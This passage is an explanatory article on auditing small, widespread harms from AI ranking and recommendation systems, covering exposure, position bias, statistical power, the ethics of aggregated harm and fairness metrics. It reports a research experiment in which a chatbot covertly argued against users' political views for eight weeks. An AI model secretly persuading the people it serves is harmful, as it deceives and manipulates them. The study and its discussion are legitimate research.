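# Auditing small, widespread harms from AI rankings and recommendations

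## How rankings and recommendations hand out chances of being seen

A ranking system orders a large collection of items, such as job applicants, advertisements, posts or products, for one user at one moment. A recommendation system does much the same, often without a search, and may show only a few items or just one. Most of these systems now rely on machine learning models, which estimate from past data how well each item suits the request. The user sees the result, but the provider (the person or firm behind a profile, ad, post or product) usually doesn't, and gets only whatever attention the result brings.

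Users can look at only a limited number of results, so every ranking divides scarce attention among providers. A slight skew in that division can go unnoticed in any single result and still do a group of providers great harm over millions of results. A diffuse harm is a loss of this kind, made up of many shifts in probability that are each too small to notice or contest alone. Finding one takes some knowledge of how the systems work and a little statistics.

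### From request to result

Large systems can't evaluate every item closely for every request, so they narrow the options in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender design, describes the three usual stages. Candidate generation selects a small set of plausible items from billions, ranking scores that set with a more complex model, and re-ranking adjusts the order for business aims such as variety, fairness or revenue.

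LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has published figures for these stages in its own search engine. In the system described in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search* (Behdin, Song and colleagues, 2025), a user describes a job in ordinary language. Software converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the jobs with the closest embeddings. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site's job and people searches draw on a collection of up to 1.3 billion documents. Retrieval keeps 1,000 of them, and a small language model then scores the top 250.

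The model receives the query, the details of one job and an instruction to judge whether the two match. The job's score is the probability that the model's next word is "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the system ranks the jobs by score. Behdin and colleagues put the capacity this requires at 3.15 million items per second. The newer version that Borisyuk and colleagues describe also predicts clicks and applications, so the order reflects what users are likely to do as well as what fits the query. The system applies business rules last, including limits on budgets and pacing.

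A job posting can lose visibility at any of these points. Retrieval may miss it, the model may score it slightly too low, or a business rule may move it down the list, and whoever posted it sees none of this.

### Fixed and stochastic rankings

A fixed ranking gives the same order each time the same user sends the same request. A stochastic ranking draws the order at random from a set of possible orders, so the same request can give different results. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) argues for randomness because a fixed list always ranks the same one of two equally good items higher.

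LinkedIn's score for a given searcher, query and item stays the same as long as the model does. But Borisyuk and colleagues report that the average number of items scored per query falls from 250 to 130 at peak load. A job that retrieval ranks 200th may therefore get a score when traffic is light but not when it is heavy.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, bring in chance by another route. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, lay out, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them. With a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, the probability of each token is

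$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/\tau)}.$$

At a temperature near zero, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and higher temperatures spread it out. Each new token affects the next draw, so a different opening phrase can lead to a different brand. A temperature of zero removes the deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical answers, because the way a company serves the model can also add variation. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gives this caveat for its own rerun of 150 car requests at temperature zero.

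SparkToro, a marketing research firm, repeatedly gave the same prompts to ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews. Each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. The share of answers in which a brand appeared varied less than its place in the list.

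That share is an estimate of the brand's output probability, which is the chance that a system shows, recommends or names a given item in response to one request. For a language model, it is the share of answers that would name the item if someone repeated the same prompt under the same settings indefinitely. For a fixed ranking, the output probability is either 0 or 1 for any single request, and it can fall between them only when averaged over different requests. A listing that reaches the top slots in 50 of 1,000 different searches has an output probability of 5% over those searches.

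A probability shift is the difference between an item's or group's output probability and what it would be under a stated baseline. The baseline might be the same profile with a different name, or an equal chance for equally relevant items.

A small change in a model's internal probabilities can cause a large change in its output. Sun and Zhang imagine a model that chooses between two diaper brands, Pampers and Huggies, and always picks the more likely one. If the internal probability of Pampers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, every answer switches from Huggies to Pampers, and the output probability of Pampers jumps from 0 to 1. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.49, no answer changes. If the model instead picked each brand in proportion to its probability, the rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would produce about two more Pampers answers in a hundred.

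### Position bias and exposure

Being on a list does little for an item if users don't look that far down. Position bias is the tendency of users to look at higher positions more than lower ones, whatever items are in them. Click records alone cannot establish it, because a good ranking puts the better items on top, and those would draw more clicks anyway. On a platform for short-term work, for instance, the chance that a user marks an item as a favourite falls by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. The platform did not randomize the order, so *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) describes the drop only as consistent with position bias.

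Changing the order of results makes it possible to separate the effect of an item's position on clicks from the effect of its quality. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* reports that users of a search engine clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but clicked the result originally ranked fiftieth more often than that when researchers moved it to first or second place. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) found that higher ranks also drew more clicks in a digital library that shuffled its recommendations at random. Relevance mattered too, as a rank drew 29% more clicks on average when it held the most relevant item.

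Thumbtack, a marketplace where customers look for plumbers, dog walkers and other professionals, ran a less disruptive experiment on live traffic. In half of its searches, the software swapped the professionals in one pair of positions, nearly always neighbouring ones. Demsyn-Jones (2022), in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, found that position bias fell steeply over the first few positions and was almost flat between the 11th and the 19th. It was also much weaker than in the company's earlier estimates from unrandomized records, which had included some of the effect of quality.

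AI agents that shop on a user's behalf also have a position bias. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) shuffled eight products on a mock shopping page with two rows of four. All three models they tested favoured the top row, but each favoured different columns.

Exposure combines the chance of a position with the value of that position. It is the attention an item can expect, computed from its chances of appearing at each position and the attention each position gets:

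$$\text{exposure}(i) = \sum_{k} P(i \text{ appears at position } k) \times a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the attention that position $k$ gets. Demsyn-Jones gives 1, 0.6 and 0.4 as illustrative weights for the first three positions. A listing that comes first half the time and third half the time then has an exposure of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which beats the 0.6 of a listing that always comes second. Diaz and colleagues use a version in which attention shrinks by a constant factor with each step down the list. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, carry it over from search to recommendation, with a separate figure for each pairing of user and item.

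Small differences in score can lead to large differences in exposure. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of four equally suitable workers whom a model trained on biased records scores at 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89. The top two are in a blue group and the other two in a red group. If the four positions get attention of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, the blue group's exposure is 0.75 and the red group's is 0.1875, a fourfold difference, although their average scores differ by only 0.02. Fairness metrics compare the exposure an item or group gets with a target exposure, which is what it should get under a stated standard.

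Providers want work or sales, and exposure is only a stand-in for these. In another example from Patro and colleagues, both groups get equal exposure, but a prejudiced employer skips the blue worker at the top of the list, so the blue group gets less work.

### Refusals and slightly lower chances

A rejected loan, by contrast, is a decision about a particular person on a particular date. That person knows about the refusal, can ask for a reason, and can look for someone with similar finances who got the loan.

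A worker's profile might have a slightly lower chance of a good position in every search. In most searches the profile would have missed the top anyway, and nobody can tell from a single result whether the lower chance made the difference. The loss adds up over many searches, so somebody has to collect a great many results to detect it.

### Audits and the role of luck

An audit systematically checks what a system does against a stated standard. The company that runs the system, a regulator or an outsider may carry it out, either by sending test requests and recording the answers or by analysing logs of real requests. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) compares querying a chatbot repeatedly to rolling a die repeatedly to find out whether the die is fair. Żatuchin's company sells a product built on this procedure.

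Any such count carries sampling error, the difference between a sample's result and the true value that arises by chance from which results the auditor happened to collect. Suppose a chatbot names a certain brand in exactly half of its answers. An auditor who asks 20 times will count between 8 and 12 mentions in about three audits out of four. In the rest, the count will fall outside that range by chance alone.

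A significance test calculates how often luck alone would produce a result at least as far from the baseline as the auditor's. If that probability, called the p-value, is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%, the result counts as statistically significant. With a baseline of one half, a count at least as lopsided as 7 in 20 would occur by luck about 26% of the time, so 7 mentions are weak evidence of a shift. A count at least as lopsided as 4 in 20 would occur by luck only about 1% of the time, so 4 mentions would be real evidence.

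Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a shift of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Suppose the brand's output probability has dropped from 50% to 40%, which would be a serious loss. An audit of twenty questions would detect the drop only about one time in eight at the 5% threshold. In Żatuchin's simulations of brand audits, five repetitions of a prompt detected even a large difference only 15 to 19% of the time. An audit that finds no shift may have been too small to detect one, and smaller shifts take more results to detect.

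In a very large sample, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, because a significance test assesses whether chance could explain a difference, not how large it is. Many people, including people with advanced statistical training, take "significant" to mean "large", according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies. Whether a tiny difference matters depends on what is at stake each time and how often it recurs.

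### A job site with a small tilt

On an imaginary job site, workers post listings and recruiters search them. Each time a listing is a candidate for a search, it has some chance of appearing in a top slot, one of the few positions that get most of recruiters' attention. Group A's listings have a 5.0% chance each time. Group B's have a 4.9% chance against a baseline of 5.0%, so their probability shift is −0.1 percentage points. Each group's listings are candidates a total of 100 million times a year.

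The slots that group B loses are spread so thinly across all the other listings on the site that group A's figure still rounds to 5.0%. A recruiter who looks at a page of results sees nothing odd. Neither does a worker in group B, whose listing would miss the top slots in 19 out of 20 searches even without the shift.

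## When many tiny shifts add up to a harm

Whether the small tilt against group B is a diffuse harm depends on what the term covers exactly. Number the group's chances over some period from 1 to $N$. For chance $i$, let $p_i$ be the output probability that the system gives the listing, $q_i$ the output probability under the baseline, and $v_i$ the value of an appearance to the provider. The group's expected loss is

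$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(q_i - p_i).$$

The loss is a diffuse harm if $L$ is large enough to matter but each difference $q_i - p_i$ is too small for the person affected to notice or contest. When the group does better than the baseline on a chance, that chance counts as a negative loss. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and any choice of target exposure needs its own justification.

The case for taking such losses seriously has three premises:

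1. Shifts in one direction accumulate over many requests, while chance errors largely cancel.
2. Exposure changes outcomes that people care about.
3. A slightly lowered chance, or a share in a loss that nobody can perceive, counts morally.

### Why luck doesn't drown out the tilt

Luck moves a listing's results by far more than 0.1 percentage points, so it is natural to expect the tilt to get lost in the noise. Over a small number of searches it does. But each extra chance adds another 0.001 of an appearance to group B's expected loss, which is therefore 0.001 × $N$. Chance errors point both ways and mostly offset one another. Their typical size is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a count strays from its average, and it grows only with the square root of $N$:

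$$\sqrt{N \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.218\sqrt{N}.$$

| Chances | Appearances lost to the tilt | Typical variation from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 7 |
| 47,500 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 218 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 2,179 |

The loss from the tilt equals the typical effect of luck after 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 47,500 chances. Because the formula squares the shift, a tilt half as large would need four times as many chances, or 190,000. Group B has 100 million chances a year, so it loses 100,000 appearances to the tilt, about 46 times the typical effect of luck. If one appearance in 100 leads to an interview, the group loses 1,000 interviews a year.

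A single worker still can't see the drop. Suppose the group has 50,000 members, each with 2,000 chances a year to appear. The average member appears 98 times instead of 100, while luck alone typically moves a member's count by about 10.

The square-root rule assumes that chance errors are independent, but on a real site they often aren't, because one update to the ranking model can change the scores of a whole group at once. Suppose each month's update set the tilt at random to 0.1 points for or against group B. After a year, the total would typically be about 29,000 appearances up or down. Independent errors would never produce a swing that big, but the group would be as likely to gain as to lose. The premise therefore holds only if the tilt keeps its direction, which an auditor can't assume after measuring one month.

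Errors can also fail to cancel because they change what happens next. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that never suggests anything harmful, but whose users may find something harmful elsewhere if they turn down its suggestions. The chance of harm is the chance that a user turns the suggestions down, multiplied by the harmful items' share of the user's overall preferences. If tastes are fixed, the recommender can influence only whether the user accepts, so the most clickable suggestions are also the safest. If every choice pulls the user's tastes towards the chosen item, the suggestions influence the preferences too, and a recommender that ignores this can make harm more likely. The paper's proofs and its simulations based on film ratings show that small pushes can compound, but not how often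 they do on real platforms.

### From exposure to interviews

Recruiters are unlikely to interview someone whose listing never came up, so providers who lose exposure are likely to lose interviews too. But the figure of 1,000 lost interviews may be too high. That figure is based on an average of one interview per 100 appearances, and the appearances lost to a small tilt are probably not typical. They come from searches in which the listing would only just have made the top slots. If these borderline appearances lead to interviews half as often, the loss is 500 interviews. It is smaller still if recruiters scroll down or find the same worker in another search.

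A feed or chatbot can also harm users by gradually changing how they feel or what they believe. The link between exposure and outcome is less direct here, and researchers have tested it in large field experiments.

### What feeds do to the people who read them

The classic example of a tiny effect with a large total comes from Facebook. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on adult US users who visited the site on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. The researchers randomly divided these users into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then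 matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the pictures than among people who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, about 60,000 from people who responded to it directly and 280,000 from the effect spreading among close friends. The second figure rests on an estimated effect of 0.224 percentage points per friend, when chance alone could have produced up to 0.174. Even the direct effect was only a little over twice its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). A banner about voting is also much less subtle than a change in ranking.

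Facebook's other famous experiment did change what the feed selected. For a week in January 2012, the company withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, report that people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, and people who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 51st percentile. The study counted words, so it can't establish that anyone felt worse. The users had consented only by accepting Facebook's data policy. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected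 informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested political effects much more directly during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced consenting users' ranked feeds with feeds in reverse chronological order. These users spent far less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess, reports the same result for experiments that cut reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. All these changes to people's feeds were far larger than a slight tilt, so the null results seriously challenge the assumption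 that what a feed shows must shape what its readers think.

One possible explanation is that the algorithm has its effect early and the effect then persists. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one or the other for seven weeks. Turning the algorithm off left people's political views unchanged, as it had on Meta's platforms. Turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. These users had also begun to follow a larger number of conservative activists. A chronological feed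 shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so they would have kept seeing those activists' posts after switching back.

The tilt behind this result was fairly small. On average, a post in the algorithmic feed was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be conservative than a post in the same user's chronological feed. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had opted out of the default. Gauthier and colleagues concede that these people may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

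Feelings towards the other party did change when researchers targeted hostile posts specifically. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

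People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well, stop just short of zero. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Changes in anger and sadness showed up in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey afterwards. The treatment cut the reduced group's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, so a ranking that moves these posts by only a place or two is unlikely to shift ratings by two degrees.

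Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the same election, they assigned 9,386 people to either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. The alternatives, for example, promoted constructive posts or added news from a range of reliable outlets. On average they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

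The researchers preregistered ten outcomes. With ten independent tests at the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time, so the polarization result would be weak evidence on its own. The result is more believable because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect.

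### A covert tilt in a chatbot

The closest thing to a direct test of a small, hidden and repeated tilt is a chatbot experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant like the commercial ones, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

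The covert version moved people by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued for, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. A single openly persuasive conversation moved a separate group by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. The covert version had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

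"Accumulate" can mean adding up across people or growing within one person. The job-site calculation adds up small losses across many people, and it would hold even if no one person's loss grew from week to week. Showing that harm builds up within a single user requires evidence of growth, which Velez and colleagues looked for but did not find.

Data from Velez and colleagues also illustrate a risk in the argument for diffuse harm. Multiplying a small measured effect by the number of users can produce an alarming total, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise. They estimate that the covert chatbot would have changed support for a basic-income proposal by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Among ten million voters, that interval runs from 160,000 votes in the wrong direction to 370,000 in the intended one. This null result can't rule out a tiny effect, which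 is the kind of effect that matters here, but scaling it up doesn't provide evidence of one.

One reply to the null results doesn't rely on small measured effects. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes what people post, because it rewards some messages and teaches posters what spreads. An experiment that alters a few thousand readers' feeds misses this effect because it leaves posters' incentives the same. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study and expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect. Their prediction is plausible, but testing it would require a platform to change the ranking for whole communities of posters and readers at once.

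There is strong evidence that exposure changes outcomes for providers, though the rate is somewhat uncertain. Exposure also changes users' political attitudes in some settings, by modest amounts.

### Whether a slightly lower chance counts

Suppose group B does lose 1,000 interviews a year. A defender of the site could still argue that no single ranking wronged anyone, because the difference between a 4.9% chance and a 5.0% chance doesn't matter in practice. The defender might add that if none of the 100 million rankings wronged anyone, then all of them together didn't either.

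The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of the harmless torturers. Each of a thousand torturers has one victim and presses a button a thousand times. Each press raises the victim's pain by too little to feel, but by the end the pain is severe. Then the torturers change their method, so that each presses the button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer just as much, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit found it absurd to conclude that the torturers have stopped doing wrong. On his view, an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone.

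A company that runs its own job site resembles the torturer of the bad old days. It makes all 100 million rankings itself, so it can't excuse the total harm by saying that each ranking does little. The puzzle about harmless torturers arises again when many separate firms each apply a tilt that would be too small to notice on its own.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that the torturers' presses can't all be harmless. If a victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, the report has to change somewhere, so at least one press must make a noticeable difference. No torturer knows whose press it will be, so each risks causing real harm, and the expected harm is enough to make the press wrong. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that pain may have no such step. A row of colour patches can run from red to orange although every patch looks the same as its neighbours,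 and a person who has to say where red ends will pick a point without seeing a difference there. Nefsky later argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

Richard Yetter Chappell sides with Kagan. In a blog post, *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), Chappell argues that there is no good reason to believe in group harms to which no individual act makes a difference, and lists five mistakes that lead people to believe in them:

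- They round a tiny chance of a large effect down to zero.
- They claim that a system ignores small changes although it responds to large ones, and enough small changes make a large one.
- They notice that the first step in a series does nothing and assume the same of every later step.
- They treat a vague word, such as "healthy" for a fish population, as if the quantity behind it were vague too.
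- They take a threshold that depends on luck, and that nobody can locate, for no threshold at all.

Nefsky would contest the point about vague words, since a feeling may not have a precise quantity behind it. The dispute matters less for rankings than for pain, because a listing either appears in a top slot or it doesn't. About one time in a thousand, a shift of 0.1 percentage points makes a listing miss a slot it would otherwise have had, which is the structure that Kagan's argument depends on. Considering only the other 999 times, when the shift does no harm, would treat a small chance of harm as zero. Gradual changes in a user's mood or opinions are closer to the colour patches, so Nefsky's doubts have more force there.

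Scholars also disagree about whether lowering someone's chance harms them if they would have missed out anyway. Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that it does, because people have an interest in not being at risk, whatever happens later. Stephen Perry has argued that a risk that comes to nothing leaves the person no worse off. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk can wrong people by closing off safe options, whether or not it harms them. Courts have sometimes treated a lost chance as a loss in its own right. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress who was one of 50 finalists for 12 theatre contracts missed her interview because the organiser's letter came late. An English court upheld damages of £100, although nobody could say whether she would have won a contract.

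The argument for diffuse harm doesn't depend on settling this question. Over 100 million chances, random variation is so small relative to the tilt that group B is almost certain to lose roughly 100,000 appearances. On Finkelstein's view, every worker in the group suffered a small harm, while on Perry's view, a smaller number suffered a larger harm and the rest suffered none. On both views the group lost something, even if no record can identify which workers would have had the interviews.

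### One group's loss is another's gain

A page of results has a fixed number of top slots, so every appearance that group B loses goes to someone else, and the net loss across all workers on the site is zero. Recruiters are worse off only if the replacement listings suit them less.

The claim of harm is therefore about who gets the interviews, and whether it holds depends on the baseline. If group B's 5.0% resulted from an earlier tilt in its favour, a fall to 4.9% could be a correction. If the baseline is equal exposure for equally relevant listings, the same fall transfers slots from people in group B to others who had no better claim to them.

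### The same total, spread out or concentrated

Group B's 100,000 lost appearances average two for each of its 50,000 members. The total would be the same if the site never showed 1,000 of the group's listings and treated the other 49,000 fairly. A worker whose listing never appeared in 2,000 chances would have a definite complaint, because that would essentially never happen by luck. Such a case would be an ordinary exclusion, not a diffuse harm as defined above. An auditor who looks only at the group's average can't tell the two cases apart.

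Most people would think the buried listings are the worse case, and some philosophers doubt that the evenly spread loss adds up to a serious complaint. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast. Scanlon holds that the station should rescue him however many viewers are watching, because no single viewer's annoyance is as serious as the technician's pain, and the annoyances don't add up to something that is.

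Scanlon's example fits a feed that makes millions of people very slightly sadder better than it fits the job site. Each viewer's annoyance stays small whatever happens. On the job site, the 50,000 workers all face the same small risk in advance, which averages a fiftieth of an interview each, but the actual losses are whole interviews. At most 1,000 interviews are lost, and some of them would have led to jobs, so a worker who loses one has more than a trivial complaint.

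### Opposite shifts that cancel

Suppose instead that half of group B gains one percentage point and the other half loses one. The group's $L$ is zero, yet 25,000 workers get about 80 appearances a year instead of the baseline 100. A worker could easily attribute the drop to a bad year. If $L$ counts only the losses, it comes to 500,000 appearances, five times the loss from the original tilt.

Which figure to use depends on whether the gains make up for the losses, and they generally don't if they go to different people. But if an auditor counts only losses, the total will be positive even for a perfectly fair system, because chance puts some people below the baseline in any real data. The auditor therefore needs a reason, independent of the results, to expect that a particular subgroup is losing.

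Opposite shifts could also have cancelled out in the persuasion experiments. Piccardi and colleagues made one group feel warmer towards the other party and another group feel colder by about the same amount, so an average over everyone would have been near zero. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue for basic income with some users and against it with others, so they measured movement towards whichever side the chatbot had taken. They could do this because they had chosen the directions themselves, whereas an outside auditor has to discover them.

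### Safety tests that check one output at a time

Each of the job site's rankings would pass an inspection. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that AI safety work has a general weakness here, which they call trajectory neglect. They think safety researchers underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes and on outputs that a reviewer can examine one by one. One of their examples is a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer may be sympathetic and within the rules, while the conversations together make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

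They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see. First, no striking event draws attention to them. Second, other causes are always present, so a lonely person who uses a chatbot heavily may be lonely because of it or may use it because they are lonely. Third, the evaluator has to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period before measuring anything, whereas a test of single outputs has a clear target. An average can also hide a subgroup that does badly, though Li and colleagues warn that searching through subgroups can produce false findings.

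Li and colleagues' idea of accumulation is broader than the one in the job-site calculation. It includes cases in which the order of events matters or one answer changes the user's next question, which a sum of separate shifts leaves out. This broader idea also needs more evidence, and their position paper has no experiment of its own. They describe mechanisms to investigate, but do not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful or rank accumulating harms above catastrophic ones. Repetition can also help people, and the paper cites research in which AI companions reduced loneliness in the short term.

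Following users over time is slow and expensive, and it can require sensitive personal history that privacy rules exist to protect. Li and colleagues would put much less effort into it for a tool that does one isolated task than for a chatbot that acts as a long-term personal adviser. They also discuss a four-week randomized study of chatbot use by Cathy Fang and colleagues as an example of how hard the evidence is to interpret. The assigned conversation types had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who used the chatbot more fared worse, but because they chose how much to use it, the study can't establish that the chatbot was the cause.

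## Measuring who gets exposure

The loss $L$ depends on a baseline, which for rankings is usually a target exposure. Researchers have proposed several targets, and formulas for scoring how far a system departs from them. Some of these formulas suit diffuse harm well, but others give a small, steady shift a score near zero.

### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, compare groups by average exposure. For a group $G$ with $|G|$ members,

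$$\text{exposure}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \text{exposure}(i).$$

Their simplest standard, demographic parity, requires the same average exposure for every group, however relevant its items are. A second standard takes relevance into account. If $U(G)$ is the average chance that a user would find one of the group's items relevant, exposure should be proportional to it:

$$\frac{\text{exposure}(G_0)}{U(G_0)} = \frac{\text{exposure}(G_1)}{U(G_1)}.$$

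Dividing the left side by the right gives a ratio that equals 1 when the standard holds. A third standard applies the same rule to clicks.

Singh and Joachims call the second standard "disparate treatment" and the third "disparate impact", terms from US discrimination law. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, rename both ratios because exposure itself affects providers' prospects and is therefore already an impact. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) objects that the click standard includes relevance, while disparate impact in law concerns only unequal outcomes. Both ratios also differ from the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates.

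As with the blue and red workers, nearly equal scores lead to very unequal exposure in an example with six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. Singh and Joachims assume that attention at position $j$ is $1/\log_2(1+j)$, which gives 1 for the first position, 0.631 for the second and 0.5 for the third. The women's average exposure is then 0.39 and the men's 0.71. That is 45% less exposure for an average difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper puts the shortfall at 30%, which doesn't match its formula.)

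A fixed ranking uses only the order of the scores, so the gap in exposure between groups would be just as large if the differences in score were a thousand times smaller. An auditor who compared the groups' average scores would then find almost no difference.

In this example, randomizing the order to meet demographic parity closes the gap and lowers a standard measure of ranking quality by only 0.4%. But unlike the proportional standard, demographic parity would require the same ranking even if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Employers would then find an unsuitable applicant in roughly every second position.

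### Balancing attention over a series of rankings

Two equally good applicants can't both come first, so no single ranking can give them equal attention. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings. *What's in a Query* (2025) does the same over a stream of different searches. If $A_i$ is the total attention that provider $i$ has received and $R_i$ is the provider's total relevance, both on a common scale, then

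$$\text{unfairness} = \sum_i |A_i - R_i|.$$

A provider who got too little attention in one ranking can get more in a later one. For each new request, the method of Biega and colleagues orders the results to reduce the imbalance so far as much as possible, without letting ranking quality fall below a chosen floor. Even if the floor allows no loss of quality, the method can still reorder tied results.

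The sum above gives equal weight to a view in January and a view in June, but late compensation may be worth little. Patro and colleagues point out that job candidates need exposure before the vacancy is filled and news stories need it while they are new.

A more serious problem for audits is that the relevance figures can come from the system being audited. Biega and colleagues use the system's own predictions as the best available evidence of what each provider deserves. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) likewise defines a group's relevance as the average of inferred scores. Suppose the model on the imaginary job site understates the relevance of group B's listings by 2%. Their proportional share of exposure then also falls by 2%, which is exactly the drop from 5.0% to 4.9%, so the metric shows no unfairness. Biega and colleagues suggest aiming for equal attention when a ranking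 may be biased and nobody can confidently correct for it.

### Squared distance from a target

Diaz and colleagues start from a principle they call equal expected exposure: for a given request, items of the same relevance should get the same exposure on average. To turn this into numbers, they imagine an ideal system that always puts more relevant items above less relevant ones and orders ties at random. The exposure each item would get from that system is its target exposure, $\epsilon_i^*$. If $\epsilon_i$ is the exposure it actually gets, the system's score is the squared distance between the two, which expands into three terms:

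$$\sum_i (\epsilon_i - \epsilon_i^*)^2 = \sum_i \epsilon_i^2 - 2\sum_i \epsilon_i\epsilon_i^* + \sum_i (\epsilon_i^*)^2.$$

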